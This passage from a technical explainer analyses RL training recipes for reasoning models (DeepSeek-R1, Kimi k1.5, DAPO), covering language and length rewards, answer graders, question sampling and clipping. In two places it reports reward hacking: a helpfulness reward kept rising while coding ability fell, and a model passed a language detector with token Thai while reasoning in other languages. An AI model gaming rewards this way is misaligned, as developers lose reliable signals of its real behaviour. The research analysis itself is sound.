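DeepSeek adds this share directly to the rest of the reward. A correct answer with reasoning entirely in the wrong language would tie with an incorrect answer reasoned entirely in the right one, since each earns one point. Most responses would differ far less than that in language, but GRPO divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards, which can greatly magnify a small difference.

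Suppose that eight responses to a question are all correct and properly formatted. Seven have a language score of 1.0 and one has a score of 0.9. With only the correctness reward, every advantage would be zero. The language scores have a mean of 0.9875 and a standard deviation of about 0.033, so the mixed response gets an advantage of

$$\frac{0.9 - 0.9875}{0.033} \approx -2.65$$

and each of the others gets about +0.38. A single wrong answer among eight would also get −2.65. The penalty would be the same if the odd response had a language score of 0.99, because the standard deviation shrinks along with the difference. This is arithmetic from the published formulas, not a measurement from DeepSeek's run.

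The language reward matters much less when some responses are correct and others are wrong. If four of the eight responses are correct and one of those four has a language score of 0.9, this response gets an advantage of about +0.84, while the other correct ones get +1.05 and the wrong ones −1.00. The update still reinforces this response, only slightly less than the other correct ones. The language reward therefore has the most influence on questions that the model always gets right or always gets wrong. As the model learns to answer more questions reliably, a growing share of the training signal comes from the language reward.

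DeepSeek tested the language reward on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model that had already learned to reason by imitating R1's data. During reinforcement learning, the model's language consistency gradually deteriorated without the reward but stayed stable with it. Math performance was about the same in both runs, and coding performance was slightly worse with the reward. DeepSeek used the reward anyway because people find the output easier to read.

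The language reward is the only supplement in R1's pipeline for which DeepSeek reports a direct comparison with and without it. The comparison shows that the reward keeps a small model's language consistent. It is weaker evidence that the reward reduces performance, since a slight difference in coding scores between two runs could be noise. The experiment also leaves open why consistency fell without the reward. Mixing languages may have helped the model find answers, or the language may have drifted because nothing in training discouraged it.

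### What it costs to reason in one language

Later experiments suggest that a correctness reward can lead models to reason in a language other than the user's. *R3S* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model, on math questions in French, Portuguese, Japanese, Korean and Thai. When rewarded only for correctness, the model averaged 63.0% accuracy on a multilingual math test and never reasoned in the language of the question. With a bonus of 0.1 for using that language, it did so 99.9% of the time, but its accuracy was 55.6%. On the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, accuracy was 48.1% without the bonus and 36.7% with it.

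*Think Natively* (2025) also found that correctness-only training gave the highest accuracy but no language consistency, which it attributes to English responses earning higher rewards. These models reason better in English, so rewarding only correctness favors English responses.

Shafique and Marchisio (2026), in *Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs*, tested the same 7-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek started from in its language experiment. They instructed it to reason in each of eight languages on problems at four levels of difficulty. On the easiest Swahili problems, it reasoned in Swahili 89.9% of the time and got 4.5% right. At the next level, it reasoned in Swahili only 1.9% of the time and got 35.7% right. Accuracy on the Telugu problems also rose, from 22.9% to 41.9%, as the model largely stopped reasoning in Telugu. The levels contain different problems,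 so this is not a controlled comparison, but harder problems would ordinarily lower accuracy.

The same model was consistent in English and Chinese, the two languages that dominate DeepSeek's training data. DeepSeek may have found only a slight drop in performance because it enforced languages in which its models already reasoned well. DeepSeek says R1 may still reason and respond in English when questions are in other languages.

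Further training can reduce the accuracy lost by keeping reasoning in one language. In Liu and colleagues' method, the model also learns to translate problems, and it practises reasoning in a new language only on problems that it can solve in English. If all its attempts at one of these problems fail, it tries again with the opening of a correct English solution as a hint. Qwen3-4B trained this way reached 63.7% accuracy, slightly above the correctness-only run, with 100% language consistency. A weaker 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 36.2%, below the 41.9% it reached when trained on correctness alone. The translation practice means that these runs differ from the correctness-only runs in more than the reward, but the Qwen3-4B result suggests that reasoning in one language need not be less accurate.

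The timing of the language reward can matter too. In *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) first required only 10% of a model's reasoning steps to be in the target language, then raised the requirement to 95% as the model adapted. They compared this with a reward proportional to the share of steps in the target language, which resembles DeepSeek's formula but has a tenth of the weight and applies only to correct answers. The proportional reward raised language consistency quickly, but throughout training it produced lower accuracy than the gradual schedule. They attribute this to the model switching languages before it had learned to reason in the new one.

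Models can also game a language reward. Wang and colleagues reproduced the method from *Think Natively*, which checks the language of the whole response and also rewards reasoning that a judge model rates as similar to an English solution. In one of their examples, the model's reasoning was supposed to be in Thai but was full of English and Chinese words. The model had apparently learned to include enough Thai to pass the language detector while relying on the languages in which it reasoned better. DeepSeek's word count should be harder to exploit this way, because every foreign word lowers the score.

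Mixing languages sometimes helps, however. *Pushing on Multilingual Reasoning Models with Language-Mixed Chain-of-Thought* (2025) trained models on examples that keep names, quotations and key terms in Korean, with the rest of the reasoning in English. In most cases, this worked better than reasoning entirely in either language. English-only reasoning suffered from mistranslated questions, and Korean-only reasoning was less accurate. A reward like DeepSeek's would penalise this mixing even where it produces more correct answers, so the reward has to be justified by what readers want.

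### The 800,000 examples

DeepSeek used the same 800,000 examples for the second round of fine-tuning as for its distilled models. The 600,000 reasoning examples among them came from Dev2. Simple rules could not check the answers to some questions, so DeepSeek-V3 compared those responses with a reference answer. The final dataset is mostly mathematics (about 395,000 examples) and code (about 211,000), with roughly 10,000 examples each for science and logic.

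DeepSeek also removed chains of thought that mixed languages or contained long paragraphs or code blocks. These filters specify a style without rewarding it. A model that imitates the remaining examples learns to write short paragraphs in one language, even though a response with long paragraphs might have been just as correct.

The other 200,000 or so examples cover tasks for which a correctness reward is of little or no use, such as writing, translation and questions about the model itself. Many came from DeepSeek-V3's fine-tuning data. DeepSeek added program repair and web development, where it had done little reinforcement learning because the tests take a long time to run. For some non-reasoning tasks, V3 wrote a chain of thought before the answer, but a message like "hello" got none.

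DeepSeek's guidelines for this reasoning called for short paragraphs, a conversational tone and no technical formatting such as Markdown. Above all, the reasoning had to begin with the user's situation and needs, including unstated needs. Human annotators checked the results for accuracy. DeepSeek says these chains of thought helped the model interpret requests and notice constraints on format, but it does not report a comparison without them.

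### Preference models and the last 400 steps

The second reinforcement learning stage lasted 1,700 steps. It kept the language reward and the rule-based rewards for reasoning questions, and added two learned reward models for general requests, which rules could not score.

To train the helpfulness model, DeepSeek collected 66,000 pairs of responses to non-reasoning questions. DeepSeek-V3 judged each pair four times, with the order randomised to avoid favouring the response shown first. DeepSeek kept only pairs whose average scores differed clearly, and it balanced the lengths of preferred and rejected responses across the dataset so that the model would not learn to favour long ones. The preferences in this dataset are V3's judgments, although the paper describes the aim as alignment with human preferences. Human preferences enter only indirectly, through V3's training and the instructions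 in its judging prompt.

DeepSeek trained the safety model on 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe. It scores the whole response, including the chain of thought, because harmful content could appear anywhere in it. DeepSeek had the helpfulness model score only the final summary, to interfere as little as possible with the reasoning.

DeepSeek used general requests and preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps. Its researchers found that longer training with the helpfulness reward model could lead to reward hacking, where a model scores well by exploiting flaws in the reward rather than doing what people wanted. They show a training curve in which the helpfulness reward keeps rising while performance on Codeforces problems falls.

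That curve is good evidence that reward can rise while a model loses ability, but it does not by itself establish why. The model might have exploited a bias in the reward model, as DeepSeek's researchers believe. Even if the reward model judged helpfulness perfectly, though, learning to do something else might have made the model worse at programming. Separating these explanations would require knowing whether people still liked the high-scoring responses.

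In either case, DeepSeek's remedy was to stop training with the preference reward after 400 steps. That limit is part of the specification, since the reward describes the wanted behaviour well enough to follow for a while but not to maximise. DeepSeek trained with its rule-based rewards for much longer, running R1-Zero for 10,400 steps.

### What the supplements bought

*DeepSeek-R1* reports scores after every stage. All the figures here are percentages.

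| Test | R1-Zero | Dev1 | Dev2 | Dev3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition math) | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| CNMO 2024 (competition math) | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 77.3 | 78.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming contests) | 50.0 | 57.5 | 63.5 | 64.6 | 65.9 |
| Aider-Polyglot (edits to existing code) | 12.2 | 6.7 | 25.6 | 44.8 | 53.3 |
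| IF-Eval (instructions about form) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (writing and general questions) | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |
| ArenaHard (open-ended requests) | 53.6 | 77.0 | 73.2 | 75.6 | 92.3 |

Dev1 started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, not from R1-Zero, so the rows don't show one model's history. A few thousand worked examples raised the base model's AIME score from about 16% to 59%, without any reinforcement learning on Dev1 itself. That gain is more relevant than the 19-point gap between R1-Zero and Dev1. DeepSeek's researchers describe Dev1 as partly degraded and blame the small size of the cold-start dataset, which can make it seem that one model lost those 19 points by imitating the examples and then slowly recovered.

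As in distillation, the examples passed on what R1-Zero had already learned. On IF-Eval, which tests instruction following, Dev1 scores 25 points higher than R1-Zero but only 13 points higher than the base model. Part of its gain over R1-Zero comes from avoiding the damage that R1-Zero's training had done to instruction following.

R1's additions to the R1-Zero recipe improved scores on competition math and science little or not at all. R1 leads on AIME by the equivalent of about half a question out of 30, while R1-Zero leads by more than nine points on CNMO and more than four on GPQA Diamond. If DeepSeek had wanted only short, checkable answers in these subjects, R1-Zero would arguably have been the better model.

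In programming, by contrast, the supplements went along with better performance on what the correctness reward measures. R1 scored 65.9% on LiveCodeBench and R1-Zero scored 50.0%, even though R1-Zero had also trained on programming problems. Bad formatting is unlikely to explain the gap, because R1-Zero solved 98% of the easy problems. The gap is largest on the medium and hard problems. On the hard ones, the score rose from 17.1% for R1-Zero to 23.2% for Dev1 and 34.4% for R1.

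The table cannot show which supplement caused the differences in scores. That would require a controlled ablation, which removes one ingredient and trains again with the rest unchanged. Each of DeepSeek's stages changes several things at once: the first reinforcement learning stage adds correctness training as well as the language reward, and the second fine-tuning replaces the starting parameters as well as the data. R1's training also took about 41,000 GPU-hours, compared with 101,000 for R1-Zero, and its first reinforcement learning stage kept a 32,768-token limit, while R1-Zero's limit eventually doubled. R1's lower CNMO score could reflect the language reward, the rewritten reasoning, less reinforcement learning or the shorter limit.

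Scores on Aider-Polyglot jumped between Dev2 and Dev3, when DeepSeek added software-engineering examples, and DeepSeek plausibly credits those examples for the gain. The largest gains on AlpacaEval and ArenaHard came in the final stage, when DeepSeek introduced the preference models. However, ArenaHard is not a fully independent test of those models, because DeepSeek had V3 judge the training pairs with ArenaHard's own prompt format. Training may have taught R1 to satisfy ArenaHard's particular criteria.

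User votes suggest that the improvement extended beyond those criteria. A week after its release, R1 tied for first place with OpenAI's o1 and a Google Gemini model in Chatbot Arena's style-adjusted ranking, which is based on users' comparisons of anonymous responses. This result supports the pipeline as a whole but does not isolate the effect of the preference models.

DeepSeek's researchers conclude that supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning are both necessary. They argue that a model trained only by imitation would not discover long reasoning patterns, and that a model trained only on rewards would behave badly where the rewards are unreliable. Dev3's results complicate the first claim, because it matched R1-Zero on AIME by imitation alone and later reinforcement learning added less than two points. But like the distilled models, Dev3 imitated solutions that came from earlier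 reinforcement learning.

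## Kimi k1.5: a length penalty, a curriculum and a filtered question set

Moonshot AI published its report on Kimi k1.5 in January 2025, the same month DeepSeek released R1. The model takes images as well as text, and its AIME 2024 score of 77.5% nearly equals R1-Zero's. In *Kimi k1.5*, Kimi Team, Du and colleagues (2025) call their reinforcement learning framework "simplistic" because it omits three common techniques: tree search, which explores many continuations of a partial solution; value functions, which estimate the chance of success from a given point; and process reward models, which score individual steps.

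Moonshot fine-tuned its pretrained model on about a million text examples and another million with images, then on a small set of long reasoning examples. The reinforcement learning stage added a filtered question set, a trained model to grade math answers, generated tests for code, a length reward, two rules for choosing questions, and a term that kept the model close to its previous policy. Responses could run to 128,000 tokens. Moonshot's software stopped responses early when it detected repeated passages, and could penalise them.

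### Choosing the questions

If most of the training questions are algebra problems, a model can raise its average correctness reward mainly by getting better at algebra. Moonshot tagged its questions by subject and balanced the set across science, mathematics, programming and general reasoning.

Moonshot measured difficulty by having a fine-tuned version of the model answer each question ten times. It used the pass rates to remove most of the trivial questions, which provide almost no learning signal. Ten samples give only a rough estimate of the pass rate. If the model can solve a question 5% of the time, it will fail all ten attempts about 60% of the time.

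A pass rate also doesn't show whether a question is hard or just guessable. A model might score 20% because it sometimes finds the solution, or because it guesses among five plausible answers. Unlike DeepSeek, Moonshot excluded multiple-choice questions. It also excluded true/false questions and proofs. Moonshot wanted to avoid false positives, in which a model reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning and is rewarded anyway.

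Questions with open-ended answers can be guessable too, since a difficult counting problem may have a predictable answer such as 0 or 2. For general question-answering tasks, Moonshot had a model guess each answer eight times without a chain of thought and dropped the question if any guess was right. If the model guesses a question correctly a quarter of the time, this test has a 90% chance of removing it. If it guesses correctly 5% of the time, the chance is only 34%, so some lucky guesses will still earn rewards during training. The test also removes questions that the model has memorised or can solve in one step, but those would have taught it little about reasoning.

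The guess test is especially useful in a recipe with a length penalty, because a lucky guess needs no working. It will therefore often be the shortest correct response and receive the largest bonus for brevity. Moonshot does not report a run without the test, so its effect on the trained model is unknown outside the company.

### Deciding which answers are correct

Moonshot trained two models to grade answers because a program that compares text would treat equivalent expressions, such as $a^2 - 4$ and $(a+2)(a-2)$, as different answers. Each grader was given the question, the reference answer and the response to be graded. One directly produced a score, and the other reasoned step by step before giving a verdict. Moonshot trained each on roughly 800,000 examples. In manual spot checks, the first was right 84.4% of the time and the second 98.5%, so Moonshot used the second.

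A model trained against a grader that is wrong 15% of the time could learn to exploit the grader's errors, a risk DeepSeek avoided in R1-Zero. Moonshot's grader has an easier task than a model that judges helpfulness, because it is given the reference answer. But Moonshot measured the grader's 98.5% accuracy on a sample of responses, and the policy will keep exploring responses outside that sample during training.

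Many programming problems on the web come without tests. Moonshot had k1.5 write programs that generate tests, then ran ten known-correct submissions on each test. A test counted as valid if at least seven submissions produced matching results, and a problem entered the training set if at least nine passed all its valid tests. In a sample of 1,000 contest problems, about 614 did not need a special judge, a custom program for problems with more than one acceptable output. Of these, 323 survived the whole process, so the checking method partly determined which problems the model trained on.

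### The warm-up and the update rule

Before reinforcement learning, Moonshot fine-tuned the model on a small set of long solutions with verified answers, which it obtained by prompting a model to reason at length. It designed the examples to show planning, evaluation of intermediate steps, reflection and exploration of alternatives. As with R1's cold-start data, this means the correctness reward can't be credited with inventing these habits, though it may have made them more frequent or more useful.

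Moonshot's update rule resembles GRPO but differs in two ways that matter for the length reward. For each question $x$, the previous version of the policy, $\pi_{\theta_i}$, produces $k$ responses with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_k$ and mean $\bar r$. The update follows

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\left(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_j \mid x)\,(r_j-\bar r)\;-\;\frac{\tau}{2}\,\nabla_\theta\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_j\mid x)}{\pi_{\theta_i}(y_j\mid x)}\right)^{2}\right)$$

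where $y_j$ includes the chain of thought. The first part raises the probability of responses that beat the group's average. The second pulls the policy back towards its previous version, with strength $\tau$. Working out the second gradient shows that each response has a net weight of

$$(r_j - \bar r) - \tau \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_j\mid x)}{\pi_{\theta_i}(y_j\mid x)}$$

If a response's reward is 0.75 above the average and $\tau$ is 1, the net weight reaches zero when the response's probability has grown by a factor of $e^{0.75}$, or about 2.1. The weight falls gradually, whereas GRPO's clipping stops the update abruptly. Like DeepSeek, Moonshot refreshes the reference model during training; Moonshot does so at every iteration.

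The other difference from GRPO is that Moonshot does not divide by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so a small difference in reward stays small. If two of eight responses are correct, each correct one gets a weight of +0.75 and each wrong one gets −0.25.

Moonshot left out a value function partly to save computation and partly to influence how the model reasons. If a model makes a mistake, notices it and recovers, a good value function would penalize the mistaken step. A reward based only on the final answer reinforces the whole sequence, including the mistake, which Moonshot's researchers think helps the model learn trial and error. They present this as a hypothesis and ran no comparison to test it.

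Moonshot tested whether training needs to make wrong answers less likely by comparing its method with ReST, which only imitates the best responses sampled from the model. The training curves show that Moonshot's method learned from fewer samples, but the text gives no final scores for either method.

### The length reward

During reinforcement learning, k1.5's responses grew much longer. Moonshot's researchers say that this improved performance, but that long reasoning is expensive and people often don't like it. They added a length reward that compares each response with the others in its group:

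$$\lambda_i = 0.5 - \frac{\mathrm{len}(i) - \mathrm{min\_len}}{\mathrm{max\_len} - \mathrm{min\_len}}$$

A correct response receives $\lambda_i$. A wrong response receives the lower of $\lambda_i$ and 0, so it can lose reward for being long but can't gain any for being short. If all the responses have the same length, the length reward is zero. Moonshot multiplies the length reward by an undisclosed weight and adds it to the correctness reward.

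The table shows an example group of four responses, with an assumed weight of 1. The last two columns show each response's reward minus the group's mean reward, which is 0.75 in both cases.

| Response | Length reward | Total reward | Weight in the update without the length reward | Weight in the update with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 1,000 tokens | 0.5 | 1.5 | +0.25 | +0.75 |
| Correct, 3,000 tokens | 0 | 1.0 | +0.25 | +0.25 |
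| Correct, 5,000 tokens | −0.5 | 0.5 | +0.25 | −0.25 |
| Wrong, 2,000 tokens | 0 | 0 | −0.75 | −0.75 |

The longest correct response still scores higher than the wrong one, as it would for any length-reward weight below 2. But its weight in the update is now negative, so training makes this correct response less likely. In this example, the sign changes once the length-reward weight exceeds 0.5. *QLPO* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) identifies this change of sign as a danger of length penalties in general.

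The formula also sets no target length. If the correct responses to an easy question range from 1,000 to 1,010 tokens, the shortest gets +0.5 and the longest −0.5, just as if they ranged from 1,000 to 5,000. The formula keeps favouring shorter responses however short they become, and only a loss of accuracy counteracts this. *Learning When to Stop* (2025) adapted the formula for models that do some of their reasoning in internal vectors. It applied the penalty only to correct responses and centred it on zero, so that a group's total reward could rise only if more answers were correct. The penalty could still lead the model to give shorter but less accurate responses.

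#### Why Moonshot added the penalty late

In early experiments, Moonshot found that the length penalty could slow the initial phase of training. The company therefore trained without the penalty at first, then applied it at a constant weight for the rest of the run.

The formula may explain the slowdown. Suppose three responses are all wrong, with lengths of 1,000, 3,000 and 5,000 tokens. Their length rewards are 0, 0 and −0.5, so after subtracting the mean, the two shorter responses have positive weights of about 0.17 and the longest has −0.33. The correctness reward contributes nothing because all three are wrong, so the update only trains the model to give shorter wrong answers. Groups like this are common when the model is weak, and they may also be the ones in which longer reasoning would eventually have found an answer.

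GRPO would make the problem worse by magnifying small differences in length, as it does with DeepSeek's language reward. The three weights would become +0.71, +0.71 and −1.41, however small the penalty. *LEAD* (2026) makes the same point about any group whose responses are all correct or all wrong. Under Moonshot's rule, the effect shrinks in proportion to the penalty.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, show that a length term can sharply reduce accuracy under GRPO. They trained Qwen3-1.7B with a brevity bonus for correct answers, and in three runs they added a small length term for wrong answers. All three runs collapsed, with MATH-500 responses shrinking from about 5,550 tokens to under 1,500 and accuracy falling from 88.8% to between 61.8% and 66.2%. Of two runs with only the bonus for correct answers, one finished with 84.4% accuracy at 2,255 tokens and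 the other collapsed to 59.6%.

Lee and colleagues conclude that length terms on wrong answers make collapse structurally likely. Three failures are weak evidence for that, since one of the two runs without such a term also failed. Their formula also penalises short wrong answers most, but they assume in their explanation that long ones lose more, so it is unclear which the runs penalised more. Dividing by the standard deviation caps GRPO's advantages, at $\sqrt{15} \approx 3.9$ in a group of 16, contrary to their argument that the advantages can grow without limit when responses are nearly the same length. The runs do show that a bonus for short correct answers can be enough to make a small model collapse under GRPO.

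How the length term enters the reward may also matter. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) found that adding a length term to the task reward lowered task performance at every weight it tried, while multiplying the two allowed steady improvement. With multiplication, a wrong answer worth 0 stays at 0 whatever its length, so shorter answers no longer score higher in groups where every answer is wrong.

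### Curriculum and prioritized sampling

Curriculum sampling, one of Moonshot's two rules for choosing training questions, starts with easier questions and moves to harder ones, based on labels such as school grade or competition level. A weak model rarely solves very hard problems, so early attempts at them use a lot of computation and produce few correct responses to reinforce.

Prioritized sampling tracks the model's success rate $s_i$ on each question and picks questions with probability proportional to $1 - s_i$. A question the model solves 10% of the time comes up nine times as often as one it solves 90% of the time.

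On its own, this second rule would most often sample questions that the model never solves, where the correctness reward has no effect. The update rule offsets this. It does not divide by the standard deviation, so the total contribution of the correct responses in a group is proportional to $s(1-s)$. Multiplying by the sampling probability gives $s(1-s)^2$, which is largest at a success rate of one third. Together, the two rules concentrate learning on questions that are hard for the current model but within reach. Questions that the model never solves still take up computation, which is one reason to introduce the hard ones late.

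Moonshot tested the curriculum against uniform sampling from the whole question set. Both runs began with the full mix of questions, but the curriculum run switched to hard questions alone at iteration 24. Moonshot says the curriculum significantly improved performance, but presents the result as a chart and gives no scores in the text.

The curriculum run included more hard questions in total, which alone could explain its advantage, so the comparison doesn't show that the order of the questions mattered. A third run with as many hard questions as the curriculum run, spread evenly through training, would separate the effect of order from the effect of quantity. The experiment also moves from mixed to hard questions, which differs slightly from the easy-to-hard progression that Moonshot describes elsewhere.

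Moonshot's other ablation compares model sizes. A smaller model that learned to reason at greater length scored about as well as a larger one, though the larger model generally used its tokens more efficiently. None of the published ablations removes the length reward or prioritized sampling.

### Whether shorter reasoning costs accuracy

If long reasoning improves performance, a length penalty reflects the developer's preference for shorter output and lowers accuracy. Moonshot's short version of k1.5 fits this pattern. After ordinary reinforcement learning, Moonshot ran a separate phase with the length reward and a much lower limit on response length. This model scored 60.8% on AIME 2024 with an average of 3,272 tokens, which is strong for such short responses but almost 17 points below the full model's score.

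Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *DLER*, argue that much of the usual loss comes from faulty optimisation. They use a crude length penalty that gives any response longer than 4,000 tokens a score of 0, even if it was on its way to a correct answer. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 on competition math and found three problems with using this penalty under ordinary GRPO.

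The cutoff makes rewards noisy, especially early on, and dividing by each group's standard deviation then distorts the advantages. Liu and colleagues divided by the standard deviation across the whole batch, which gave about three points more on AIME 2024 at a similar length. Clipping was also blocking updates to words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", which often begin a new line of reasoning, so they raised the upper limit. At the start, all 16 responses scored 0 on nearly half of the questions. They used a filter from the DAPO recipe to replace these questions and those with 16 perfect scores.

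With all three repairs, the model's average AIME response fell from 13,241 tokens to 3,230, while accuracy went from 55.4% to 55.6%. A 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 29.8% to 34.4%, with responses about a fifth as long. Liu and colleagues also tried more elaborate length penalties within the repaired recipe. These changed how much accuracy the model gave up for shorter responses, but did not improve the trade-off itself. On this evidence, a developer should fix the optimiser before choosing a penalty, since the choice is then largely about how much accuracy to give up for brevity.

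The repaired recipe shortened incorrect solutions the most. On AIME, the 7-billion-parameter model's correct solutions fell from an average of 245 reasoning steps to 108, and its incorrect ones from 736 to 131. Much of the original length was in solutions that never reached the right answer, so the cuts lost few correct ones.

There are two reasons for caution about the accuracy figures. First, the trained models had received extra math practice that the starting models had not, which could have hidden a loss from shorter reasoning. Second, when Liu and colleagues applied their method, with a looser limit of 6,000 tokens, to a stronger 8-billion-parameter model from NVIDIA's Nemotron family, its AIME score fell from 66.4% to 63.5%. They attribute the drop to the quality of the public training data, and they recovered the loss by merging part of the parameter changes back into the original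 model, which made responses somewhat longer. Another possible explanation is that a stronger model's reasoning contains less unnecessary text. That would also help explain why the short version of k1.5 lost so much accuracy, but two models are too few to establish this.

Chen and colleagues provide a better comparison, since both of their runs included math training with the same correctness reward. Their method generates 16 responses to each question and keeps eight for the update. It preserves the proportion of correct answers but favours short correct responses, which the update reinforces, and long wrong ones, which it discourages. On a 1.5-billion-parameter model, ordinary GRPO increased the average response length on OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad problems, from 9,265 to 17,138 tokens, while selective sampling reduced it to 6,621. Accuracy was 50.7% with ordinary GRPO and 50.0% with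 selective sampling. In this test, then, selective sampling achieved nearly the same accuracy with more than 10,000 fewer tokens per response, without any preference for brevity in the reward. However, ordinary GRPO did not lengthen responses in every such test, and the selective runs generated twice as many responses per question.

Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Think Longer to Explore Deeper*, penalise wrong answers for being too short. Each question has a target length somewhat above what the starting model would write. A wrong response loses 0.1 for every 3,000 tokens it falls short of the target, and a correct response loses nothing. When every response in a group is wrong, this penalty favours longer responses, whereas Moonshot's formula favours shorter ones.

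Rewarding length alone raised accuracy but also led the model to pad its reasoning with repetition. Wang and colleagues therefore added a penalty for repeating the same ten-token sequence too often. Adding both the length reward and the penalty to GSPO, a variant of GRPO that computes probability ratios for whole responses, raised Qwen3-4B-Base's average on five math tests from 49.4% to 53.8%. Adding them to ordinary GRPO raised the average from 43.6% to 46.9%, although the AIME 2025 score fell from 18.7% to 16.4%.

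These results are compatible with DLER's because the models started with different tendencies. The distilled models had been trained to imitate R1's long reasoning and often continued long after it had stopped helping. Qwen3-4B-Base had no such training and tended to stop before it had tried enough approaches. Shortening the distilled models' responses and lengthening Qwen3-4B-Base's can therefore both correct a fault the model started with. *Learning When to Stop* builds this distinction into its reward, which favours shorter correct responses when the model's success rate on a question is above a set cutoff and longer ones when it is below. Once a model's reasoning is about as long as its questions require, further shortening starts to reduce the number of correct answers, and how many are worth losing depends only on the developer's preferences.

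## DAPO and Dr. GRPO: clipping, question sampling and loss averaging

Researchers who tried to reproduce DeepSeek's results in early 2025 often fell short. In *DAPO*, a team from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applied plain GRPO to Qwen2.5-32B and reached 30% on AIME 2024. DeepSeek had reached 47% with the same base model. The team suspects that DeepSeek's paper left out details that matter at this scale. Their own recipe, Decoupled Clip and Dynamic Sampling Policy Optimization, reached 50%, and they released the code and training questions. DeepSeek also trained on programming and science questions, while the team used only math, so the algorithm may not explain the whole 17-point gap between 30% and 47%.

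They report the score after each addition to the recipe:

| Recipe | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 30% |
| + Overlong filtering (ignore responses cut off at the length limit) | 36% |
| + Clip-higher (loosen the upper clipping limit) | 38% |
| + Soft overlong penalty (charge for approaching the length limit) | 41% |
| + Token-level loss (give every token equal weight) | 42% |
| + Dynamic sampling (replace questions that give no learning signal) | 50% |

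Every row uses the same rule for checking answers, so the 20-point gain came from the techniques added to it. Yu and colleagues also found that the final reward on the training questions often had little correlation with accuracy on held-out validation questions.

The gain from each change depends on which others are already in place, so the table's eight points for dynamic sampling and one point for the token-level loss don't measure their separate effects. The token-level loss is partly a remedy for long, rambling responses, which the overlong penalty was already discouraging when the loss was added. If the loss had been added first, it might have raised the score more. The table covers six of the 32 possible combinations of the five changes. Isolating each effect would require removing each change from the full recipe in turn, and preferably repeating the runs, since a one-point difference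 on a 30-question exam is less than a third of a question.

### Clip-higher

The usual clipping range restricts unlikely tokens much more than likely ones. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a token with probability 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 before clipping removes the incentive to raise it further. For a token with probability 0.9, the ceiling is 1.08, which is above the maximum possible probability, so clipping doesn't limit its rise. Training can therefore freely reinforce tokens that are already likely, but it raises the probability of unlikely ones slowly, even when they lead to correct answers.

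In early runs, Yu and colleagues found that entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, fell rapidly. Responses to some questions became nearly identical, which left GRPO with little to compare. The tokens that hit the upper clipping limit had an average probability below 0.2, which is consistent with clipping holding back unusual choices.

Clip-higher raises the upper limit to 0.28, so the rare token can reach 0.0128. The difference is small for one batch of responses, but the limit applies afresh to each new batch, so the increases compound. A token that hit the limit every time would need 22 batches to get from 0.01 to above 0.5 under the old limit and 16 under the new one. The lower limit stays at 0.2 because loosening it could let training push some tokens' probabilities to zero, after which the model would never sample them again.

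DeepSeek used a far looser limit for R1, with $\varepsilon = 10$. The DLER experiments on shorter reasoning also needed a higher upper limit, so that clipping would not restrict updates to words such as "Wait". Clipping tends to favour what the model already does, which is one proposed explanation for why some models improve under random rewards.

### Overlong responses

The baseline run penalized any response that hit the length limit, even if its reasoning was sound. Overlong filtering leaves these responses out of the loss. This change alone raised the score from 30% to 36%, which suggests that the penalty was hurting training.

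Yu and colleagues later added a gentler penalty. Responses of up to 16,384 tokens lose nothing. For a longer response $y$, up to the hard limit of 20,480 tokens, the added reward is

$$R_{\text{length}}(y) = -\frac{|y| - 16{,}384}{4{,}096}$$

where $|y|$ is the response's length in tokens. A correct response of 18,432 tokens is halfway through this range and loses 0.5. In this recipe a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one −1, so the long correct response still scores 0.5 and beats every wrong one. If wrong answers earned 0, a correct response just under the limit would score barely more than a short wrong one.

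Moonshot's length reward favours shorter responses at every length, whereas DAPO penalises length only near the limit. DAPO's penalty treats responses of 2,000 and 15,000 tokens the same, so a model can learn to reason at length without being penalised until it nears the limit.

### Dynamic sampling

Under GRPO, the model learns nothing from a question when its sampled answers are all correct or all wrong, and all-correct groups become more common as training succeeds. DAPO samples a group of 16 responses per question. The chance that all 16 are correct is about 19% when the model's pass rate on the question is 90%, and about 85% when it is 99%.

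For a pass rate $p$ and group size $G$, the chance that a group's answers are all correct or all wrong is $p^G + (1-p)^G$. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, applied this formula to recorded success rates on 215,608 math problems and estimated that 44% of groups of eight would give no signal.

Dynamic sampling keeps drawing questions, discarding any group whose answers are all right or all wrong, until the batch is full. DAPO thus tests each question against the current model, whereas Moonshot filtered out most trivial questions before training. The extra sampling requires more computation, but Yu and colleagues say it adds little delay because the slowest, longest responses usually determine how long a batch takes. In their comparison, the run with dynamic sampling reached the same performance sooner.

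With a pure correctness reward, unanimous groups contribute nothing to the update, so discarding them does not change its average direction. It only makes the update larger and less noisy, much as a bigger batch would. This does not hold when the reward has other terms, because DAPO checks unanimity by correctness alone and so also discards groups in which every answer is correct but the lengths differ.

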